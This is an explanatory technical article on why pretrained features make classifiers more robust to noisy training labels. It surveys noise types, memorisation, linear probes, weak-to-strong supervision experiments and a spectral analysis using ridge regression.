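# Why pretrained representations make models more robust to noisy training labels

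## What noisy labels, pretraining and weak supervision are

Machine-learning classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the animal in them or news items paired with a topic. Some of the labels are usually wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise, and the share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate. Label noise tends to lower a model's accuracy, but it usually does less harm to a model that has already trained on another, larger dataset than to one that starts from scratch. This effect first drew attention in image and text classification, where cheap labels are attractive but often wrong. It has since become relevant to the question of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

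*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites noise rates from 8.0% to 38.5% for real-world datasets. The labels in such datasets may come from paid crowd workers, text near an image on the web, or automatic rules, and these sources produce different kinds of errors.

### Kinds of label noise

The simplest description of label noise is a table of probabilities called the transition matrix, $T$. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. The diagonal therefore holds the chances of a correct label, and each row sums to 1. Take three classes, in the order dog, cat, fish, and a noise rate of 30%:

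$$
T_{\text{symmetric}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.70 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
T_{\text{asymmetric}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.70 & 0.05 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}
$$

In symmetric noise, all wrong classes are equally likely. With $K$ classes and noise rate $\tau$, each wrong class has probability $\tau/(K-1)$, which here is 0.15. In asymmetric noise, some wrong classes are more likely than others. In the second matrix, for example, a dog is labelled "cat" five times as often as "fish". In the extreme case, which Song and colleagues call pair noise, all the errors for a class go to a single wrong class.

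Both matrices describe random noise, meaning that once the true class is known, nothing else about the picture affects its label. A blurred photo of a dog is as likely to be mislabeled as a sharp one. Experimenters usually keep each diagonal entry the largest in its row, as *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) points out, so the correct label stays the most common one for every class. With ten classes and 70% symmetric noise, the correct label appears 30% of the time and each wrong one just under 8%. A model that learned these frequencies exactly and always predicted the most frequent label for each class would lose no accuracy to the noise.

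Feature-dependent noise, often called instance-dependent noise, offers no such guarantee. The chance of an error depends on the input $x$ itself, so a function $T(x)$ replaces the single matrix $T$, giving a potentially different matrix for each input. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce this noise deliberately by degrading pictures and having a pool of classifiers label them. In one example, a photograph of a dog loses contrast until the fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that could well be a black cat. The wrong label "cat" has a cause in the picture, and the same cause will affect other dark pictures of dogs.

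Automatic rules produce even more regular errors. Zhu and colleagues used labels from word lists for news texts in Hausa and Yorùbá. A text that named an African country or its capital, for example, could get the topic "Africa". About half of the Hausa labels and a third of the Yorùbá labels were wrong. Sports reports that mentioned Nairobi would all get the wrong topic because of the same rule, and a model can learn that rule as easily as the real topic, perhaps more easily.

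To study human labelling errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowd workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with three workers per image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote cut that to 9%. When the researchers instead picked a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, the rate rose to 40%. Averaged over each class, the errors look like a blend of symmetric and asymmetric noise, with trucks and automobiles confused especially often. But statistical tests showed that the errors depend on the image as well as the class, so some trucks are more likely to be mislabelled than others. Researchers still usually test on synthetic noise from a fixed $T$, because it is easy to produce at any chosen rate and easy to analyse.

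### What a large network does with wrong labels

A large network trained for long enough fits the wrong labels along with the right ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), and most later work starts from their result. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks from scratch. The networks reached 99% to 100% accuracy on the training images and about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels without any retuning of the training settings.

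The usual remedies for overfitting did not change the picture much. With explicit regularisation switched on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels. (There was an exception: one older network, AlexNet, failed to converge on random labels once the researchers added a penalty on large weights.)

Partly corrupted labels are more instructive than wholly random ones, which contain nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only a share of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks again fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Papers differ in how they count that share. Zhang and colleagues drew each corrupted label from all ten classes, including the true one, so their "50% corrupted" means 45% wrong, whereas the matrices above count only labels that are actually wrong.

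Fitting individual wrong labels in this way is called memorisation. Because of it, training error falls to zero whether or not the labels are clean, so it can't warn of label noise. A network of this size can fit any labelling of its training set, so if it learns the right answers despite wrong labels, the cause must lie in how training proceeds: where it starts (which pretraining changes), what it fits first, how far the weights may move, and when it stops.

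### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the linear probe

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before using the labels of the task at hand. An image model may pretrain on ImageNet with its class labels, or on unlabeled images with a training objective derived from the images themselves. Language models pretrain on large amounts of text by predicting missing or upcoming words. The pretrained network turns each input into a long vector of internal activations, called its representation or features, and inputs that resemble each other in useful ways tend to have vectors that lie close together. The task's wrong labels have not influenced these features, but the features may still suit the task badly if the pretraining data had little to do with it.

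Fine-tuning then continues the training on the task's own labels. Typically the practitioner replaces the last layer with a new one that has an output for each class, and in full fine-tuning every weight in the network may change. Full fine-tuning usually gives the best accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. However, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that while the new last layer is still learning, the layers below it shift and distort the pretrained features, which can hurt accuracy on data unlike the training set. Full fine-tuning also leaves the network all the capacity that Zhang and colleagues' networks had, so a pretrained model can still memorise noisy labels, and if it memorises less, or later, reduced capacity can't be the explanation.

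A linear probe leaves the pretrained network frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features. If the feature vector is $h(x)$, the probe computes $W h(x) + b$ and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, which contain 20,490 parameters for 2,048 features and ten classes, compared with millions or billions in the frozen network. This directly limits memorisation. A two-class linear classifier on $d$ features can fit any labelling of $d+1$ examples, except in degenerate arrangements, so a probe can still memorise a small dataset, but with many times that number of examples it almost certainly cannot fit random labels exactly.

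Because of the same restriction, a probe does well only if a flat boundary in the features already separates the classes. This makes it useful for measuring whether the classes are separated that way, but a poor choice for classifying when they aren't. In the experiments in the survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), probing needed the fewest resources of the ways to adapt a pretrained model but performed the worst, with an area under the ROC curve of 59.5%, where guessing gets 50%.

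### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) set up an experiment in which the wrong labels came from another model. People train today's AI systems partly by judging their outputs, but future systems may produce work too complicated for people to judge reliably. Since nobody could test supervision of superhuman models directly, the team tested an analogy, with a small model in place of the human and a large pretrained model in place of the superhuman one.

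For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half and fine-tuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the second half with a probability for each class, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model, the strong student, on that half using only the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained before this fine-tuning, with compute that spanned seven orders of magnitude.

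The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}
$$

If the supervisor scores 60% on the test set, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduced its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, would also score 60% and get a PGR of 0, while a student at 55% would get −0.25. Because the PGR is divided by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, it is very sensitive to small changes in student accuracy when that gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and the same ceiling, one percentage point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5. A high PGR means that the student is close to what the same model would have achieved with correct labels, which may still be poor.

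Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely between tasks. On 22 language benchmarks, including tests of sentiment, ethics and commonsense reasoning, the PGR rose with the size of the student. It was above 20% even for very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, the PGR fell as the student got larger. It could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero for the smallest supervisors. The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to how companies train their assistants. The model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

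Those figures are for plain fine-tuning. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. No method the team tried, including this one, worked on all three tasks.

The basic result has held up outside OpenAI, but the size of the gain varies widely. EleutherAI, an open-research group, used a small Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B and got a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where there was a gap to recover, although most of its attempts to improve on plain training failed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23.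 A team of AI agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, but that a trial on a production-scale model brought no significant gain. PGR evidently depends heavily on the method, the dataset and the pair of models, so a single figure may not show how well weak supervision works in general.

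### Whether the two effects are the same

The strong student seems to be another pretrained model that trains on partly wrong labels and ends up more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues relate their problem to the noisy-label literature, but warn that a weak model's errors are instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

With unlimited training data, a model that matched randomly noisy labels perfectly would still learn that "dog" is the most common label for dogs, so it would get the dogs right. A weak supervisor gives the same picture the same label every time, so a student that matched its labels perfectly would copy every mistake and have a PGR of 0. A student can therefore beat its supervisor only if it fails to match some of the labels, and most of those labels must be wrong.

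Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model may outperform its supervisor because of concept salience. It may already represent the right concept so prominently that a few hints are enough to elicit it, while the supervisor's particular mistakes correspond to nothing as prominent. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of the idea, the labels favour the supervisor's flawed rule, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

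Some evidence suggests that pretraining matters here. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Only later checkpoints surpassed their supervisors, and success correlated with the degree to which a model encoded high-level concepts as directions in its activations. This fits the salience account, but many other things also improve during pretraining. There is also no agreed measure of salience, so it is easy to use it to explain results after the fact.

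Does a student model outperform its supervisor for the same reason that random wrong labels barely harm a pretrained model? Does either result depend on how salient the right concept was in the model before training on the labels began?

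## How much pretraining helps when labels are wrong at random

In 2018 it wasn't clear that pretraining improved a model's final accuracy, even with correct labels. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) argued in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that it mostly saves training time. They trained networks to locate objects in COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training photographs, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. After a typical fine-tuning schedule, the pretrained network led 40.3 to 36.8 in average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the predicted boxes match the real ones. After three times as many steps, the network trained from scratch had caught up, scoring 41.3 to the pretrained network's 41.1.

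The network without pretraining could also catch up with much less data. With 10,000 photographs, it scored 25.9 against the pretrained network's 26.0, even though the training settings were chosen to suit the pretrained network. With very little data, it fell behind. It scored 9.3 against 16.0 with 3,500 photographs, and 3.5 against 9.9 with 1,000, although both networks fitted the 1,000 training photographs equally well. The pretrained network also stayed ahead on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of about 15,000 photographs with fewer objects in each.

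The kind of pretraining matters too. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that on COCO, models trained from scratch scored up to 1.4 points higher than models pretrained on ImageNet's class labels. Models pretrained without labels, using BEiT or MAE, scored up to 1.4 points higher than those trained from scratch.

None of these experiments corrupted the labels. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted that a network trained from scratch can match a pretrained one on clean data, but argued that it can't on corrupted data. Catching up takes longer training, which makes the network memorise more of the wrong labels.

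### The 2019 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of the images in CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They pretrained a Wide Residual Network, a standard type of image classifier, on these smaller images. Then they fine-tuned all its weights on the 50,000 training images of each CIFAR dataset, with some of the labels corrupted. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from scratch on the corrupted labels.

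A single number $s$, the corruption strength, set the amount of noise. With $K$ classes, the transition matrix was

$$
T = (1-s)\,I + \frac{s}{K}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top
$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a matrix of ones. Each label stays as it is with probability $1-s$. Otherwise a random draw from all $K$ classes replaces it. The paper's text describes the replacement as an incorrect class, but under this formula the draw can land on the true class again, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The noise rate is therefore $s(1-1/K)$, so a strength of 0.6 with ten classes means that 54% of the labels are wrong.

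The researchers used eleven strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measured the error on correctly labelled test images at each. They joined the eleven points with straight lines and reported the area under the resulting curve, which is close to an average of the test error over all strengths. Lower is better:

| Dataset and starting point | No correction | Forward correction | Gold loss correction, 5% trusted labels | Gold loss correction, 10% trusted labels |
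|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Without any correction, pretraining reduced the area by 45% on CIFAR-10 and by 29% on CIFAR-100. If anything, this understates the effect. At strength 1 the labels are completely random, so any network that learns from them alone gets about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. That point adds 4.5 to the area both with and without pretraining. Without it, pretraining reduced the CIFAR-10 area by slightly more than half.

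The other columns use methods designed for noisy labels. Forward correction estimates the transition matrix from the noisy data and adjusts the training objective to match. It helped much less than pretraining. Gold loss correction estimates the matrix using a small set of trusted labels, which are known to be correct. Combining it with pretraining worked best. A pretrained network with 5% trusted labels did better than a network trained from scratch with 10%.

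ImageNet contains many dogs, cats, birds and trucks, so the network may already have learned most of the CIFAR-10 classes from clean labels. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and pretrained again. The area under the error curve on CIFAR-10 was 14.5, slightly better than the 15.9 with all classes included. Removing relevant classes is unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably reflects variation between runs. The network evidently doesn't need to have seen labelled examples of the same classes. It may still need features that suit them, but it could learn many of these, such as fur and wheels, from the other 847 classes.

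Pretraining also helped with a different pretraining dataset and a different architecture, though not always by the same amount. Pretraining on Places365, a dataset of scenes rather than objects, gave areas of 19.3 on CIFAR-10 and 49.5 on CIFAR-100. With a different architecture and ImageNet pretraining, the area fell from 23.7 to 14.8 on CIFAR-10, but only from 46.5 to 41.0 on CIFAR-100. The improvement on CIFAR-100 ranged from about 11% to 29%, depending on the architecture and the pretraining data.

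The area under an error curve cannot show whether a model is robust to noise or just more accurate at every noise rate. If one model is five points more accurate than another whether trained on clean or noisy labels, its area is smaller, but noise harms both models equally. If pretraining makes a model more robust, the model's lead over one trained from scratch should grow as the labels get worse. Hendrycks and colleagues' error curves do rise more slowly for the pretrained networks, but later experiments give clearer figures.

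### Whether the pretrained networks just stopped sooner

A bigger problem with the comparison is that training could change the pretrained networks much less, and any network will memorise less if training barely changes it. The networks from scratch trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) at a learning rate of 0.1, with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the units during training. The pretrained networks, when used without correction, trained for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, without dropout. Epochs times learning rate is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure the pretrained networks' weights could move only a thousandth as far.

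Hendrycks and colleagues saw short training as part of the benefit, since a pretrained network needs only a little fine-tuning to do well. That is reasonable as practical advice, but the networks trained from scratch may well have been past their best when the researchers measured them. The training curve for one such network, at strength 0.6, shows test performance getting worse late in training as the network memorises. Giving both groups the same schedule wouldn't solve this, because ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 would teach a randomly initialised network very little. Comparing each network at its own best epoch is more informative.

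Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, provide the figures for this. They trained a large image network on Stanford Cars, which has 8,144 training photographs of 196 car models, at ten noise rates, either from scratch or from ImageNet weights. They searched for good training settings separately for the two starting points and trained every network until it converged. For each they recorded the best accuracy at any time during training and the accuracy at the end. With symmetric noise, where the replacement label was always wrong, the results of standard training were:

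| Noise rate | Pretrained, best epoch | Pretrained, end | From scratch, best epoch | From scratch, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 89.9 |
| 20% | 81.3 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 69.0 |
| 40% | 69.3 | 56.8 | 40.4 | 37.2 |
| 60% | 47.5 | 32.8 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

With correct labels, the two networks are almost equally accurate, as He and colleagues would have predicted. When each is measured at its best epoch, the pretrained network is 29 points ahead at 40% noise and 38 points ahead at 60%, so earlier stopping can't explain the gap. At 40% noise, the pretrained network is more accurate at the end of training, after memorising many wrong labels, than the network trained from scratch is at its best epoch.

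Pretraining raised the best accuracy by a lot, but the pretrained network still memorises wrong labels, so training to the end can lose much of the benefit. At 40% noise, its accuracy fell 12.5 points between its best epoch and the last, compared with 3.2 for the network trained from scratch. The drop was far larger on Mini-ImageNet, the other dataset in the study, where the pretrained network went from 76.1% to 19.7% at 80% noise. Mini-ImageNet is a poor test of how much pretraining helps, though, because its pictures come from ImageNet and the pretrained network had already been trained on them with correct labels.

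I would not take the 29 points as the effect of pretraining in general, though.

The 29-point gap comes from one small dataset and a network with little regularisation. When Jiang and colleagues added dropout and tuned it, accuracy at 40% noise rose from 40.4% to 59.0% for the network trained from scratch, but only from 69.3% to 71.9% for the pretrained one, which cut the gap to 13 points. The dataset has only about 42 photographs per class, of which about 25 keep their correct label at 40% noise. Pretraining helps even with clean labels when data are this scarce, as He and colleagues found, so the noise may hurt the network trained from scratch partly by leaving it too few correct examples. Choosing the best epoch also requires clean labels, which people with noisy data often lack.

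On tabular data, by contrast, pretraining's lead did not grow with label noise. In *SCARF*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) pretrained small networks on 69 datasets whose examples are rows of numbers and categories. Without using labels, their method replaces 60% of the entries in a row with values from other rows and trains the network to match the altered row to its original. They then fine-tuned the networks and stopped when the error on clean validation data no longer improved, which prevents most memorisation late in training.

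Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.4% in relative terms with the original labels, and by 2.3% when 30% of the labels were redrawn at random (sometimes as the true class). The gain was larger, 3.7%, when the researchers kept the labels correct but removed three quarters of them. These averages leave out datasets where the difference was too uncertain, so they may not all cover the same datasets. Pretraining seems to have made these models slightly better without making them more robust to noise.

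### Pretraining on the task's own images

Perhaps SCARF did little against noise because it pretrained on the task's own data, and so brought in no outside knowledge. Results on images count against that explanation. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, pretrained a network on the CIFAR-10 training images themselves, ignoring the labels. Their main method was SimCLR, a form of contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. They then trained the network for 10 epochs on noisy labels, and did the same with a network that started from random weights and one that started from ImageNet weights. The noise was symmetric, and the accuracies are averages over five runs:

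| Noise rate | From scratch | ImageNet | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

SimCLR's lead over training from scratch grows from 5 points with clean labels to 18 at 60% noise and 30 at 80%. Extra data can't be the reason, because the SimCLR network saw no images that the other network didn't see. On CIFAR-100, the lead of Barlow Twins, a different self-supervised method, grows from 7 points with clean labels to 18 at 60% noise.

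All the networks had the same number of supervised epochs, which avoids the mismatch in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment but creates another. Ten epochs are too few for a network from scratch to reach its potential. With clean labels it got to 83.3%, while Jiang and colleagues reached 95.2% on the same dataset with a different network and about a thousand epochs. Part of the lead in the table is therefore a head start. (The head start has a price: 100 epochs of SimCLR took about four hours, and the supervised training about ten minutes.)

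Szczecina and colleagues extended supervised training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise. The network trained from scratch took longer to peak and then lost accuracy quickly, while the pretrained network reached a higher accuracy and declined more slowly. So the pretrained network's head start can't fully explain its advantage, at least for that dataset and noise rate.

ImageNet features helped about as much as SimCLR's at low and moderate noise and much less at extreme noise. This is a more accurate conclusion than Szczecina and colleagues' statement that ImageNet weights offer "little to no advantage over training from scratch" as noise increases. At 60% noise, those weights gave a 14.5-point advantage, not far behind SimCLR's. The advantage shrank only at 80% noise, to 6 points, and the ImageNet results there varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

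The best pretraining method also depends on the task and the amount of data. On Clothing-1M, which has about a million shop images, roughly 40% of them mislabeled, 20 epochs of SimCLR on the dataset itself were enough to beat ImageNet weights. On a segmentation task with about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights were clearly better, and ImageNet pretraining followed by SimCLR was better still. General pretraining can also fail to help. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), ImageNet weights improved accuracy and slowed its decline on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of cats and dogs, but did not help on PatchCamelyon, which consists of microscope images of tissue.

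### Larger and more recent models

Szczecina and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a vision model that Meta pretrained without labels on a very large collection of images. The task was to classify land use in satellite pictures. When label noise rose from zero to 40%, a network of the same type trained from scratch fell from 90.0% to 83.2%, and the fine-tuned DINOv2 network fell from 96.8% to 92.9%, so DINOv2's lead grew from about 7 points to 10. A linear probe on the DINOv2 features started lower, at 94.4%, but lost only 2 points. The best network pretrained on the satellite pictures themselves lost even less, falling from 97.6% to 96.2%. The larger scale of DINOv2's pretraining evidently didn't make up for the difference between ordinary photographs and satellite pictures.

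For language models, comparisons with training from scratch are rare, probably because a large language model trained only on a few thousand labelled texts would be useless. Most recent studies measure only how much accuracy a pretrained model loses to label noise. *NoiseBench* (2024) does make the comparison, using crowd workers' labels, and found that DistilBERT, a small language model, overfitted to the wrong labels with or without pretraining.

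*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports such losses for three models that learned to tell positive from negative reviews, with some of the labels flipped:

| Model | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

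All three models performed well with 20% noise, but Qwen2 was close to chance at 40%. With two classes, 40% noise is severe because the correct label outnumbers the wrong one by only 60 to 40. Qwen2 did worse than the smaller GPT-2, so these results don't show that larger models are more robust. The training methods also differed, since all of GPT-2's weights were fine-tuned, while only small added components were trained for the other two. Flipping 30% of the labels is very unlikely to have helped Llama 2, so its 95.1% score at that noise level is a reason not to rely much on any single figure.

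*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) lets us compare wrong labels with missing ones. Khan and Misri fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that picks among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Laya scored 86.9% with the original labels. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered its score by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Each result comes from a single run.

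At 40% noise, about 1,690 of the examples still had their original labels, and accuracy was about 78%. When Khan and Misri trained Laya on only 1,413 examples, all with their original labels, it reached 84.8%. With 564 such examples, it still reached 79.8%. The wrong labels therefore did more harm than removing the mislabeled examples would have done, and pretraining did not make the model ignore them.

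## How the geometry of pretrained features separates clean labels from noise

The effect of pretraining is easiest to analyse in a linear probe, because noisy labels can't change frozen features.

### Why random errors cancel out

Suppose a pretrained network gives similar features to all photographs of dogs and clearly different features to photographs of cats, and 30% of the labels in each class are wrong at random. A linear probe applies the same weights to every photograph's features, so if training raises the "cat" score of one mislabelled dog, it also raises the score of every dog with similar features. Since 70% of those dogs are labelled "dog", raising all their "cat" scores makes the overall fit worse. The probe fits the group best by following its most common label, which is the correct one.

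Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying How Self-Supervised Features Improve Training from Noisy Labels*, proved a version of this for two classes. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture with certain features really shows a dog, and let $e$ be the chance that a label is wrong, which is the same for both classes. The probability that the picture has the label "dog" is then

$$
(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p
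$$

If each label in a two-class dataset is flipped with probability $e$, a picture that has probability $p$ of showing a dog gets the label "dog" with probability $(1-e)p + e(1-p)$. As long as $e$ is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when $p$ is. With $e = 0.3$, a picture that is 80% likely to show a dog has the label "dog" 62% of the time. The best decision boundary is therefore the same with noisy labels as with clean ones.

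The two error rates must be equal for this to work. If 40% of dogs are labeled "cat" but every cat is labeled correctly, "dog" is the more common label only for pictures that are at least 83% likely to show a dog. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would call too many dogs cats.

The theorem applies to any frozen features, even those of an untrained network, so it can't explain why pretrained features are better. It also assumes that a linear classifier can reach the best boundary and that there is enough data to find it. Pretraining may help with both. When data are limited, a probe with hundreds of features can find feature combinations that happen to match the wrong labels, and how much noise it fits this way depends on how the features vary.

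### Prominent and minor directions

The features of $n$ training examples form a matrix $F$, with a row for each example and a column for each feature. A direction in feature space is a weighted combination of features, and every example has a position along it. The singular value decomposition of $F$ finds the direction along which the examples vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, which is large if the examples vary a lot along it. In a good image model, dogs and cats might lie at opposite ends of a direction with a large singular value, while a direction with a small one might mostly reflect the background of a few pictures.

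The positions of $n$ examples along one direction form a list of $n$ numbers. The labels form another such list, for example with +1 for each dog and −1 for each cat. If a prominent direction separates dogs from cats, its list closely resembles the list of correct labels. Random errors don't resemble any direction in particular, so they spread roughly evenly over all $n$ independent lists of this length. With 5,000 examples, the 40 most prominent directions contain on average 40/5,000 of the noise, or 0.8%. A probe that uses 1,280 directions can fit about 26% of the noise.

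Correct labels can follow prominent directions even without pretraining. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) compares true and random labels for pairs of classes from two standard image datasets, using directions derived from a mathematical description of a two-layer network at the start of training. True labels lie mostly along the prominent directions, while random labels spread almost evenly across all of them. Some of the alignment must therefore come from the images themselves, and pretraining can explain the results in the previous section only if it improves on that alignment.

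### A worked example with ridge regression

Ridge regression shows how a classifier can use this difference. It is linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$
\min_W \; \|\hat{Y} - FW\|^2 + b\,\|W\|^2
$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ contains the noisy labels and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. The predictions reproduce a fraction $v/(v+b)$ of the labels' component along each direction, where $v$ is that direction's squared singular value. With $b = 0.1$, ridge regression fits 91% of the component along a prominent direction with $v = 1$, but only 1% along a minor direction with $v = 0.001$.

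For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, with 20% of the labels in each class flipped. In this example, one prominent direction, with $v = 1$, matches the correct labels exactly, and the other 999 directions all have $v = 0.001$. Since 80% of the noisy labels are correct and 20% are wrong, their component along the prominent direction is 0.6 times the correct labels, and the rest lies along the other 999 directions.

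| | Dog labelled "dog" | Dog labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Label | +1 | −1 |
| Component along the prominent direction | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Component along the minor directions | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Prediction when minor directions have $v = 0.001$ | +0.549 | +0.530 |
| Prediction when all directions have $v = 1$ | +0.909 | −0.909 |

A positive prediction means "dog". With one prominent direction, the classifier correctly identifies the mislabelled dog, almost as confidently as the correctly labelled one. When all directions are equally prominent, it fits 91% of both the noise and the correct labels, so it reproduces every wrong label.

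The penalty matters as much as the features do. If $b$ falls to 0.0001, ridge regression fits 91% of the minor directions too, and the prediction for the mislabelled dog drops to −0.85. A large gap between prominent and minor singular values makes it possible to choose a penalty that keeps the correct labels and removes most of the noise, but someone still has to choose it. (Stopping training early can have a similar effect.)

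### Measurements on pretrained image features

Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* that linear probes on frozen features can fail badly without a suitable regularization penalty. They trained probes on features from three ImageNet-pretrained image networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with symmetric label noise. With the default penalty, the EfficientNet-B0 probe's accuracy fell from 88.8% with clean labels to 49.0% when 40% of the labels were wrong.

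Wang and Zhang then restricted the probe to the most prominent directions, which they calculated without labels. The first 40 directions contained at least 98.5% of the differences between the class averages in all three networks, and about ten were enough for 90%. At 40% noise, a probe on roughly the first 60 directions of EfficientNet-B0 reached 85.0%, 3.8 points below the full probe trained on clean labels. The restriction did not help when the labels were clean.

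Did the probe improve because the directions were prominent, or just because there were fewer of them? Wang and Zhang compared the prominent directions with random ones, reporting the best number of directions in each case:

| Network, at 40% noise | All directions | Best set of prominent directions | Gain from prominent directions | Gain from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.0 | 76.7 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
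| VGG-16 | 60.4 | 73.2 | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.0 | 85.0 | 36.0 | 27.0 |

More than half of the gain came from giving the probe fewer directions, regardless of which ones. That makes sense if much of the problem is that the probe has 1,280 features (512 for the other two networks) and only 5,000 examples to learn from. The remaining 5 to 9 points came from the prominence of the directions.

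A stronger penalty worked slightly better than removing directions. When Wang and Zhang chose the settings using 1,000 correctly labelled images, the probe on all of EfficientNet-B0's features scored 85.9% at 40% noise, compared with 85.3% for the best restricted probe. This fits the ridge formula, because a penalty shrinks minor directions gradually and can keep the little useful information they contain.

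The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-100. Removing minor directions didn't help at 20% noise, and it added only 1.7 points at 40% and 4.3 points at 60%. With a hundred classes, the probe probably needs many more directions to tell them apart, so removing the minor ones discards more useful information.

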